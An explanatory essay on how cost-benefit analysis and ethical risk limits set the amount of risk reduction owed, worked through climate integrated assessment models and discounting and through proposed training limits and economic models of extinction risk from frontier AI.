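# Cost-benefit analysis and ethical limits on risk: how much risk reduction is owed in climate policy and frontier AI

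## What is being asked, and what the cost tools measure

Cost-benefit analysis puts the costs and benefits of each option in one unit, usually money, and recommends the option with the largest net benefit. A risk limit is the most risk an activity may impose, set before, or separately from, any consideration of the cost of meeting it. Either can be used to decide how far to reduce a risk, and the two can give different answers. Economists and philosophers have disputed for decades which should govern climate policy. In 2025 and 2026 the same choice became a practical one for the companies that train the most capable AI models and the governments that may regulate them.

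In climate policy, the question is how far and how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. According to Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026), the 2015 Paris Agreement commits countries to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world will exceed 1.5°C, at least temporarily. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even on the path with the smallest excess, warming would peak at around 1.7 to 1.8°C in the middle of the century, and global emissions would have to fall 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. Countries' present pledges would cut emissions by 5 to 8 percent and 11 to 15 percent by those dates. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's projections for warming in 2100 as 2.8°C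 if current policies continue, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and keep up similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming would differ for each of these outcomes.

In AI the question is how far to limit the training of frontier models, the most capable ones. A training limit is any rule that stops, caps or slows that training. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced two modest limits. Anthropic had delayed pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, and it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the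 Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a much stronger limit, a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible followed by an international deal, because he thinks only many years of slowdown can make the risk very small.

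### Efficiency, duty and means

Arguments about climate policy and frontier AI tend to conflate three questions: how much risk reduction is efficient, what the people who create a risk owe and to whom, and how they can meet that obligation most cheaply. The complaint that the 1.5°C goal costs too much could concern any of the three. An economist may mean that avoiding the last tenth of a degree costs more than the damage it would do. A finance minister may mean that people alive now do not owe so large a sacrifice to people born later, or that poor countries do not owe it at all. An engineer may accept the goal and mean only that governments are pursuing it with expensive measures while cheaper ones go unused. Evidence that settles one of these complaints can leave the others unresolved. For example, a fall in the price of solar panels changes the cheapest way to meet a temperature goal and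 may well change the efficient level of risk reduction, but it does not by itself determine what rich countries owe to poor ones.

The same confusion can easily arise with training limits. Lifland estimates that a 14-day waiting period, if developers kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Delaying one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continued would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates this. Such estimates help to compare limits by the delay they produce. They don't measure how much delay developers owe the public. They also don't measure how much the public would gain, since a month of delay lowers the risk only if somebody uses it to make the models safer.

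### Costs, benefits and the price of a small risk

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst lists the options, predicts the effects of each, converts the effects into money, scales down later ones with a yearly discount rate, and adds them up. Climate analyses often measure damage with a social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts usually measure a benefit by what the people who receive it would pay for it. Only the total counts, so it doesn't matter who gains or loses. Under US flood-control law of the 1930s, which helped make the method official, the test was whether the benefits exceeded the estimated costs, whoever received them. If a project passes this test, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but the test doesn't require them to.

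Instead of measuring willingness to pay, an analyst can ask what people would accept as compensation for going without the protection. Asking what they would accept presumes that they have a right to the protection, whereas asking what they would pay presumes that they don't. The sums can differ a good deal, because a person's income limits what she can pay but not what she can ask for. The choice of measure therefore brings a view about what people can claim into the calculation before the analyst has compared any options.

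Safety usually becomes more expensive as people buy more of it, because they take the cheap measures first. Net benefit grows as long as the next unit of risk reduction costs less than it is worth, and shrinks after that. The efficient level is therefore where the value of one more unit (marginal benefit) equals its cost (marginal cost). Let *r* be the cut in each person's yearly risk of death, *N* the number of people, *v* the value of preventing one expected death, and *C(r)* the yearly cost. The analyst chooses the *r* that maximizes *vNr* − *C(r)*, which is where *C′(r)* = *vN*. This means society should keep buying safety until preventing one more expected death costs *v*. The condition puts no ceiling on the remaining risk, which can be large where safety is expensive, or far lower than any regulator would have demanded where it is cheap.

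The quantity *v* is the value of a statistical life, which is the total people or governments will pay for many small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call the life "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose it will be. The figure is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

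Economists draw such values from surveys and from markets, for instance from the extra pay that workers get in dangerous jobs. But people often misreport their preferences in surveys, and workers may not know the risks they run. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so a government that applies a single figure to everybody isn't using what each individual would pay. Policymakers in the United States use roughly $10 million, according to the economist Charles Jones's paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* Jones calculates from this figure that a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's economic output per head, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. This extrapolates from choices about risks of 1 in 100,000, and the price of a risk a thousand times larger need not be a thousand times as high.

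Cost-effectiveness analysis takes a goal as given and finds the cheapest way to reach it, without assessing whether the goal is right. The analyst divides the cost by the effect, measured in its own unit, such as deaths prevented, years of life gained or tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided. Health services use the method widely, partly because it lets them compare treatments without putting a money value on health.

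### Three measures for a million people

A hypothetical case shows how the tools fit together. A million people each face a yearly death risk of 10 in 100,000, or 100 expected deaths a year in total. Their government can take three measures whose effects add up.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in risk (per 100,000) | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per expected death prevented | Risk left (per 100,000) |
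|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 5 | 50 | $2 million | 5 |
| B | $240 million | 3 | 30 | $8 million | 2 |
| C | $380 million | 1.9 | 19 | $20 million | 0.1 |

At $10 million a life, measure A's benefits are well above its cost. Measure B is also worthwhile, with benefits of $300 million for $240 million, but measure C costs $380 million and brings benefits of only $190 million. An analyst who follows cost-benefit analysis therefore stops after B and accepts the remaining risk of 2 in 100,000, or 20 expected deaths a year.

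The analyst has to assess the measures one at a time to see this. All three together cost $720 million and prevent 99 deaths, or about $7.3 million per death prevented, so the package passes a crude cost-benefit test. But A and B alone yield a net benefit of $460 million, and adding C reduces it to $270 million.

Now suppose the government sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the yearly risk to each person. Measures A and B together leave the risk at 2 in 100,000, and every other pair leaves it higher, so the government has to take all three. That lowers the risk to 0.1 in 100,000, well inside the limit. (If the government could buy part of C at the same rate, it would need only about half, for $200 million.) Cost-effectiveness analysis ranks A ahead of B and B ahead of C under either rule, so the ranking doesn't determine whether the government should stop at 2 in 100,000 or go further.

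The two rules also depend on different facts. A change in the cost of a measure or in the value of a statistical life can move the efficient stopping point, but not the limit. If engineers find a way to deliver C for $150 million, its cost per death prevented drops to about $7.9 million, and the efficient stopping point moves from 2 to 0.1 in 100,000. If economists instead lower the value of a statistical life from $10 million to $7 million, measure B fails the cost-benefit test, and the efficient stopping point rises to 5 in 100,000.

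Who bears the risk also matters. If the 20 deaths left after B all fall among 10,000 people who live near the source of the danger, each of them faces a yearly risk of 200 in 100,000, a hundred times the average. The cost-benefit total does not change as long as every death counts for the same sum. A limit on each person's risk gives a very different result, because those 10,000 people face 200 times the limit while everyone else faces no risk. A cap on total deaths, say ten a year, would treat concentrated and evenly spread risk alike.

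### What a limit has to specify

Whoever sets a risk limit must therefore specify which harm counts, to whom, over what period and with what probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

Most climate goals and AI rules are less complete than that. A temperature goal specifies an outcome but not how likely governments must make it. According to the Mail & Guardian, the UNEP path that exceeds 1.5°C by the least has a 66 percent chance of holding peak warming to about 1.7 to 1.8°C, and about a 50 percent chance of bringing it back to 1.5°C or below by 2100. Under the text of the goal, one government could say this path meets it while another could say a 50 percent chance is too low.

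AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model triggers extra safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such thresholds can imply an unstated tolerance for risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes to make that tolerance explicit for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, by stating thresholds as expected harm. Expected harm is a total, so it resembles the cap on deaths in the example more than the limit on each person's risk. The proposals of November 2026 give no numbers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he did not specify the initial limit, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI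 development*. Amodei would let a qualified agency set capability thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for them.

### The rival views

The cost-benefit view holds that the right amount of risk reduction is the efficient level, properly calculated. Its defenders regard a limit without a cost test as arbitrary, since the money spent meeting it might do more good elsewhere. The view can still support action against catastrophic risks. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to make the case for preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that democratic governments should not be guided by one prominent argument from longtermism, a view that gives great weight to the far future, because the argument would justify extreme costs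 to the present generation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies the cost test selectively. It argues that rules preventing developers from deploying certain models in certain ways would need careful cost-benefit analysis, but that a duty to register large systems with the government has little downside.

According to the limit-first view, moral judgment must set the risk limit, and cost tools only help to keep within it. People who hold this view agree that safety requires sacrifices, but they argue on grounds of rights, consent and fairness that adding up gains and losses can't show what anyone owes to those who bear the risk. OpenAI's November essay sets out a limit somewhat like this. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would choose to go without superintelligence forever if the only way to get it were for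 people to give up control of their future. Taken literally, this means no benefit could justify giving up that control. But OpenAI is describing itself, attaches no probability to the statement, and in the same essay cites AI's benefits as grounds for continuing to build.

Many people hold a mixed view. They rule out some risks whatever the benefit, use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much further to reduce risk below that limit, and reconsider the limit if keeping it proves ruinous. Amodei's position has elements of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) weighs the benefits humanity would lose by not building AI against the recklessness of building it too fast. In his November essay, he adds that governments should be able to block models that present an unacceptable risk.

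Safety engineers use a version of the mixed view, the principle that operators should reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators can stop when the cost of further reduction far exceeds the benefit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a risk owner who may go ahead with a system once further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. Suppose the government in the example sets an upper limit of 5 in 100,000 and applies this principle below it. It must take measure A whatever it costs, and it takes B because B is worth more than it costs. Measure C costs twice what it is worth at $10 million a life, so the decision depends on how large a disproportion counts as gross. If the threshold is a cost 1.5 times the benefit, the government can leave C out, but if it is 3 times the benefit, the government has to include it.

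## Calculating how far to cut emissions

To find the efficient level of climate protection, economists have to compare costs that must be paid now with benefits spread over centuries, in a world warmer than any they have observed. They use integrated assessment models, which combine simple models of the economy and the climate. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). The American economist William Nordhaus built the first version around 1990 and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this kind of modeling. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version.

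### From emissions to an efficient temperature

DICE represents the world as one economy that makes one good, and it advances in five-year steps. Capital, labor and productivity determine output in each step. Output times carbon intensity (the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output) gives industrial emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that carbon intensity initially falls by 1.5 percent a year. The policy variable, *m*, is the share of emissions that governments prevent. A carbon-cycle module calculates how much of the remaining carbon dioxide stays in the air, and a climate module converts the concentration into warming. In the model, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3°C, the middle of the UN climate science panel's range.

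A damage function then converts warming into lost output. In a working paper that preceded the published article, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) give the share of output lost as 0.00347*T*², where *T* is warming in °C since 1765. The loss is about 3.1 percent of output at 3°C and 7.0 percent at 4.5°C. Of the 3.1 percent, 1.6 percentage points come from a survey of published studies, 1.0 from a study of tipping points such as thawing permafrost, and 0.5 from the modelers' own judgment about what the studies leave out. The studies mostly omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. Barrage and Nordhaus fitted the function to warming of up to 4°C and warn against using it beyond that. It also has no threshold at which damage jumps, so it can't represent the catastrophic losses that some economists think should dominate the decision.

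Cutting emissions costs output too. The share of output lost in 2020 is 0.109*m*²·⁶, where *m* is the fraction of emissions prevented, so preventing all emissions would have cost about 11 percent of world output, while preventing half would have cost about 1.8 percent. The exponent makes the last cuts by far the most expensive. Barrage and Nordhaus derive the cost of reaching zero emissions from the price of a "backstop", a set of technologies that could replace all fossil fuels, which they put at $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2050. They expect the cost of zero emissions to fall to 2.7 percent of output by 2100.

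The last step is to rank the possible paths. For each period, the model takes the well-being that an average person gets from consumption, multiplies it by the population and by a discount factor, and adds up the results:

*W* = Σ *L*(*t*) × *U*(*c*(*t*)) × *P*(*t*)

Here *L* is population, *c* is consumption per person, *U* is well-being and *P* is the discount factor. A computer searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that makes *W* largest. That path is efficient because, in principle, the cost of preventing one more tonne of emissions on it equals the social cost of carbon.

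| Policy | Emissions prevented in 2050 | Warming in 2100 | Damage in 2100, share of output | Gain over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 10% | 3.6°C | 4.4% | none |
| Paris pledges, extended | 27% | about 3°C | 3.1% | $85 trillion |
| Efficient path | 39% | 2.6°C | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
| Limit of 2°C | 55% | 2.0°C | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

The gains are in present value, summed over the whole period of the model. Holding warming to 2°C costs about $12 trillion compared with the efficient path, or roughly 0.2 percent of the world's total discounted consumption. On these figures, economists who reject the 2°C limit as inefficient are objecting to a much smaller loss than the one from continuing with current policy. But both paths assume that every country takes part from 2025 and charges the same carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic. They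 couldn't find a realistic path to 1.5°C. It would have required emissions to fall almost to zero within five years, through either a collapse in output of around 75 percent or implausibly fast cuts.

### Discounting a loss a century away

Most climate damage lies far in the future, so the results depend heavily on the discount rate. Economists commonly build the rate from the Ramsey formula:

*r* = *d* + *ng*

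The first term, *d*, is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which people's well-being counts for less merely because they live later. The term *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term *n*, aversion to inequality, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *n* is 1, a 1 percent rise in someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth 1 percent less to them.

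The two terms give different reasons for discounting, and *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, 2020) works out what each implies. With *d* at 1.5 percent, the well-being of someone living 100 years from now counts for 77 percent less than that of someone alive today. At 0.5 percent, it counts for 39 percent less. The second term would apply even if every generation counted equally. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people a century from now will be about seven times richer, so with *n* at 1 an extra dollar is worth as much to them as 14 cents is to people today. If they were poorer than people now, *g* would be negative and their losses would weigh more than ours.

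The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government by the economist Nicholas Stern. Stern used roughly 0.1 percent for *d*, 1 for *n* and 1.3 percent for *g*, which give a rate of 1.4 percent. He thought the only good reason to give later people less weight was the small chance that humanity would die out before they were born. Nordhaus objected in 2007 that such a rate was far below what investors earn. He used about 1.5 percent for *d*, 2 for *n* and 2 percent for *g*, which give a rate of 5.5 percent.

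Suppose a policy would prevent $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. Its value today is $1 trillion divided by (1 + *r*)¹⁰⁰:

- At 1.4 percent, the divisor is about 4.0 and the policy is worth about $249 billion.
- At 5.5 percent, the divisor is about 211 and the policy is worth about $4.7 billion.

A government that used Stern's rate would pay fifty times as much for the same protection as one that used Nordhaus's. Most of the gap between the rates comes from how rich the two economists expected later generations to be and how much less they thought a dollar is worth to the rich. Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points, though people often describe the disagreement as one about impatience. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's *d* and kept his own *n* and *g*, his rate would have been 4.1 percent and the policy would have been worth $18 billion.

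Future economic growth has to be forecast, and past forecasts have been poor. The 1992 version of DICE projected world output of $109 trillion in 2100, while the 2016 version projected $816 trillion. Part of the difference comes from a change in how currencies are converted, but Barrage and Nordhaus still call the record "a complete disaster" in their working paper. The 1992 version's climate projection was much more accurate, with warming of 1.17°C by 2015, compared with 1.15°C in the 2023 version.

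In DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus start with a riskless return of 2 percent a year and add half of the 5 percent premium that investors earn for bearing the risks of the whole economy, because they judge that climate investments share about half of those risks. The resulting discount rate starts at 4.5 percent and declines over time because future growth is uncertain. When they ran the model at constant rates instead, the social cost of carbon for 2020 was $32 per tonne at 5 percent, $87 at 3 percent, $176 at 2 percent and $485 at 1 percent.

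### Why the efficient temperature fell

Successive versions of the model have recommended quite different amounts of warming.

| Model | Damage at 3°C, share of output | Discounting | Efficient warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | 2.1% | *d* = 1.5%, *n* = 1.45 | 3.5°C |
| DICE-2016 as updated in 2020 | 6.7% | *d* = 1.5%, *n* = 1.45 | 2.0°C |
| The same, with median expert values | 6.7% | *d* = 0.5%, *n* = 1 | 1.4°C |
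| DICE-2023, as published | 3.1% | 4.5%, declining | 2.6°C |
| DICE-2023 working paper, lower rate | 3.1% | 2%, constant | 2.2°C |
| DICE-2023 working paper, higher damage | 9% | 3.9% on average | 1.9°C |

Hänsel and colleagues made the 2020 update to test whether the UN's temperature goals could be efficient in Nordhaus's own framework. They changed one part of DICE-2016 at a time to show the effect of each change. They first corrected the carbon cycle, which overestimated how much carbon dioxide would build up if emissions were low, and the temperature equations, which no longer matched the large climate models. This lowered the efficient warming from 3.5°C to just below 3°C. They then replaced the damage function with one from a review that avoided counting the same underlying estimate several times, which lowered the figure by another 0.8°C, to 2.2°C.

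For the discount rate, they used a survey of 173 experts, who each gave a value for *d* and a value for *n*. With the median *d* and the median *n*, the efficient warming fell to 1.7°C. When they instead ran the model once for each expert, the median result was 2.0°C. Finally, they assumed lower emissions of other greenhouse gases, allowed carbon dioxide removal from mid-century, and limited how fast emissions can fall. With these changes, the efficient warming was 2.0°C with Nordhaus's discounting, 1.8°C for the median of the experts' runs, and 1.4°C with the median values. Warming stayed below 2°C under 76 percent of the experts' views and below 1.5°C under 32 percent.

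Hänsel and colleagues conclude that discounting mattered most, but this depends on the order in which they change the model. In the original DICE, the median expert values for discounting alone lower the efficient warming by 1.1°C, more than the new damage function does. After the climate science and damages are updated, the same values lower it by only 0.5°C, and the median of the experts' runs lowers it by 0.2°C. Discounting has a larger effect on the price of carbon. In the final model, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $82 with Nordhaus's discounting and $208 with the median expert values.

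Nordhaus's own discount rate also leads to 2.0°C once the other parts of the model are up to date. Someone can therefore reject Stern's view of what we owe future people and still find the 2°C goal efficient, if they accept the higher damage estimates. Nordhaus accepted part of the correction. DICE-2023 has a carbon cycle based on the climate model that Hänsel and colleagues used, and its damages are nearly twice those of the 2016 version. But Barrage and Nordhaus have reservations about the sample and procedures behind the higher damage estimates, and they use those estimates only in an alternative case. They find that the 2°C goal passes the cost-benefit test in that case, or with a constant discount rate of 2 percent.

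Other economists have reached similar results. In *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, Glanemann and colleagues put a damage function estimated from countries' past growth into the 2013 version of DICE. They found an efficient warming of about 2°C, which moves to 1.5°C or 2.5°C if the climate is more or less sensitive to carbon dioxide. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* also finds a value very close to 2°C, assuming medium costs of cutting emissions and a low discount rate. With other costs and discount rates from the published literature, the efficient warming ranges from 1.1°C to 3.5°C. This range includes both the goals of the Paris Agreement and the figure that Nordhaus once offered against them.

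### Whose losses count

DICE models one average person in each period, so it applies *n* between generations but not between rich and poor people alive at the same time. Hänsel and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out differences in income and exposure to damage. Income weighting, or equity weighting, accounts for these differences by multiplying each person's loss by the value of an extra dollar to someone with her income.

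Suppose one tonne of carbon dioxide does $40 of damage to people who earn $60,000 a year and $20 of damage to people who earn $6,000. The unweighted total is $60. If *n* is 1, a dollar is worth ten times as much to the poorer group, so the weighted total is $240 in the richer group's dollars ($40 plus $200) and $24 in the poorer group's dollars ($4 plus $20).

The right figure to use depends on who pays to prevent the damage. If rich people can avoid emitting the tonne for $100, the policy fails the unweighted test but easily passes the weighted one. If poor people must pay $30 to avoid emitting it, the policy passes the unweighted test but fails the weighted one. Income weighting therefore favors deep cuts paid for by rich countries and can count against cuts that poor countries must fund themselves.

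Supporters of unweighted totals reply that governments can help poor people more cheaply through taxes and aid than through climate policy. That may be true within a single country. But no authority collects compensation between countries, so there the argument depends on transfers that may never happen.

A high *n* supports a high discount rate, but under income weighting it also gives more weight to poor people's losses. At *n* = 1.45, the value in DICE-2016, a dollar is worth about 28 times as much to the poorer group in the example, and the damage measured in the richer group's dollars rises to about $600. An economist who discounts losses in 2126 because people will be rich by then has to explain why losses in Bangladesh today shouldn't count for more, given that people there are poor.

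A related difficulty is that valuing deaths by what the victims would have paid to reduce their risk of dying gives less weight to the poor. *The mortality cost of carbon* adds deaths from heat and cold to DICE-2016 and leaves the discount rate and the other damages unchanged. Its main measure is the number of deaths caused by an extra tonne of emissions, which can be calculated without a price on a life or a discount rate. Including those deaths in the social cost of carbon requires both.

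### New damage estimates, and one retraction

US agencies began formally using the social cost of carbon in 2010. Lazarus (2024) cites estimates of $51 per tonne from the government's interagency working group and $185 from an influential 2022 academic study. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) settled on $190 in 2023. Much of the gap between the two official figures comes from discounting. EPA's central rate was 2 percent, at which DICE-2023 gives $176. Barrage and Nordhaus find that the major recent estimates are close together when they use the same discount rate.

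*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig 2026), the paper Lazarus was discussing, is an exception. It estimates that 1°C of warming reduces world output by more than 20 percent in the long run. Earlier studies mostly compared hot and cool years within countries. Bilal and Känzig instead use natural swings in global temperature, which correlate strongly with extreme weather, unlike swings in a single country's temperature. Their abstract puts the social cost of carbon above $1,200 per tonne, roughly 18 times the DICE-2023 figure under current policy.

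The size of this effect is uncertain. The world has only one temperature record, so the estimate rests on much less independent variation than a comparison of many countries, and it's harder to separate the effect of a warm year from other events in the world economy at the time. The estimate also changed between drafts. In November 2024, Bilal and Känzig reported a 12 percent loss per degree and a social cost of $1,367 per tonne. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research center at a French business school, places the paper at the upper end of current damage estimates. Still, the paper has passed peer review at a leading journal, and it tests a channel that country comparisons can miss.

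If Bilal and Känzig are even roughly right, a country could gain from cutting emissions on its own. They estimate that each tonne emitted does $211 of damage to the United States alone, while the measures in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act cost about $95 per tonne (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published another high estimate in *Nature*, putting the cost of climate change at $38 trillion a year by 2049. They retracted the paper in December 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025). Two published critiques had found problems in the data and the method. In a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2025), the three researchers broadly agreed with the critics and said the changes needed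 were too substantial for *Nature* to publish as a correction. They maintain that the damage outweighs the cost of ambitious cuts, and they planned to submit a revised version for peer review.

By then, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had already based the damage estimates in its climate scenarios on the paper, as EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* recounts. The retraction removes one argument for very high damage estimates but does not support the low ones, because neither DICE-2023 nor the 2020 update of DICE relied on the paper.

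### What US agencies do with the figure

The US government has stopped maintaining an official social cost of carbon. President Trump disbanded the interagency working group by executive order in 2025. In May of that year, the White House issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), which tells agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as a statute plainly requires. If courts make an agency count the tonnes emitted, it should not put a money value on them. According to the guidance, the cases that need a money value will be "few to none". The guidance also revoked the $190 figure, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*.

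In any remaining case, agencies must follow federal guidance from 2003. That guidance requires them to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent and to count only effects within the United States, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's note *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric*. At 3 percent, $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth about $52 billion today, and at 7 percent about $1.2 billion.

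Clark justifies dropping the money value by citing uncertainty about how far human emissions change the climate, about future growth, population and technology, and about the right discount rate. Some of these uncertainties are real, as the spread from $32 to $485 within a single model shows. But leaving a benefit out of the total has the same effect as pricing it at zero. Suppose a rule would prevent 100 million tonnes a year at a cost of $4 billion. The benefit is $19 billion at $190 per tonne, and $5 billion even at the $50 that DICE-2023 gives on its efficient path. The rule passes at both values but fails if the agency leaves the benefit out. Michael Greenstone, an economist at the University of Chicago, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide federal policy.

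The practice extends beyond carbon. A New York Law Journal column on federal rulemaking (2026) describes agencies that count the costs of regulations but often disregard the benefits as too uncertain. The government is also repealing the rules to which the figure once applied. In February 2026 it revoked the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, on which federal climate rules rested (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026). In September EPA repealed part of its carbon standards for power plants, relying largely on technical, cost and feasibility findings (National Law Review, *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules*, 2026).

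### Markets or open choices

Critics of climate cost-benefit analysis say its central inputs are moral choices, so its results can't be used to determine how much protection is owed. Economists have given two conflicting replies.

Nordhaus answers that observed behavior should set the inputs. In the 2023 working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus call *d* and *n* "normative parameters", but they choose values that reproduce market interest rates and returns on capital. They add that their model does not justify the existing distribution of income, just as a marine biologist passes no moral judgment on what whales eat. The best argument for this approach is that money spent on emission cuts could be invested elsewhere. If other investments earn 5 percent a year, Stern's low rate would leave the future people it is meant to protect with less than they could have had, because it would justify spending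 on emission cuts that return 1.4 percent.

That argument works only if somebody makes the other investment and passes the proceeds on to those who suffer the damage. A country that skips the emission cuts and spends the money on itself gives them nothing. Market rates also reflect how living people trade off their own present and future consumption, and people born in 2100 have no part in those choices. There is also no single market rate to observe. In DICE-2023, a riskless investment returns 2 percent and an average risky one returns 7 percent. The choice of 4.5 percent depends on an estimate of climate risk, and Barrage and Nordhaus admit that the evidence for it is thin.

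The method can also give odd results. In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus lowered *d* from 1.5 to 1.0 percent because market interest rates had fallen. That update is sensible if *d* describes how markets behave, but not if it describes how much the well-being of later generations should count, because a fall in interest rates is no reason to change that.

Hänsel and colleagues take the other approach and make the choices openly inside the model. They accept that experts may never agree about *d* and *n*, so they run the model for every expert's view and publish the full range of results. For the middle 95 percent of views, the social cost of carbon runs from $17 to $520 per tonne. Readers can then see which conclusions hold across the experts' views. Hänsel and colleagues justify their medians by comparing them to the outcome of a vote among the experts. But that vote would include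 only specialists in discounting, not the people who would pay for the cuts or suffer the damage. The survey also mixes experts who were describing markets with experts who were giving moral advice.

Openness about *d* and *n* has another limitation, because every run still adds up gains and losses across people. Hänsel and colleagues note that economists have proposed other ways of adding, including some that give priority to the worst off. A claim that nobody may impose a certain risk on others doesn't fit into such a sum, but Barrage and Nordhaus show how a modeler can represent it as a constraint. In their 2°C run, the model finds the best path that stays within the 2°C limit. The calculation shows that the limit costs about $12 trillion, but the modeler has to justify the limit on grounds outside the model.

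## Calculating how much AI risk to accept

Economists and philosophers have also applied these tools to the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone. Some ask whether the technology's likely benefits justify that risk. Others assume companies will build it and ask how much to spend on making it safer. Answers to the first question range from refusing any risk above 0.28 percent to accepting a risk of nearly 97 percent.

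Nobody has measured the existential risk from AI. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who objected that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Several of the calculations therefore work out the highest risk worth taking, which readers can compare with their own estimate of the risk.

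### Faster growth against extinction

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones supposed that AI could raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but might also kill everyone. Lashkari's slides set out the model. Society chooses the number of years, *T*, for which it uses AI. Consumption per person grows at the rate *g* during that time, and each year brings a hazard *h*, the chance of extinction in that year if it hasn't happened yet. Society picks the *T* that maximizes

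*e*⁻ʰᵀ × *U*(*c*₀*e*ᵍᵀ)

The first factor is the chance of surviving, and the second is the well-being survivors get from their higher consumption, on a scale where extinction counts as zero.

With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, another year of AI adds a tenth to everyone's consumption and exposes everyone to a 1 percent chance of death. The trade is worth making as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption. The usual value of $10 million per life, spread over about 40 remaining years, comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times the average person's annual consumption. Society should therefore start using AI and stop once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

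How soon that happens depends on *n*, the parameter from the Ramsey formula that measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *n* is 1, society in the model uses AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. If *n* is 2, society stops after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4.4 percent. If *n* is 0.8, society never stops, because a year of life never becomes worth ten years' consumption, even though extinction is then eventually certain.

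Economists don't agree on *n*. Lashkari cites studies of how the value of a statistical life changes with income, which imply that *n* is between about 0.3 and 0.8. Other studies, based on how people work, save and invest, support an *n* above 1.

Longer lives change the result because the value of each extra year falls much more slowly than the value of each extra dollar. Suppose AI adds nothing to consumption but, if all goes well, doubles everyone's remaining life from 40 to 80 years. People who want to maximize their expected years of life should accept any one-off risk below 50 percent. If they discount later years at 3 percent, the limit falls to 23 percent. Jones found in his 2024 paper that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, and he calls this finding surprising.

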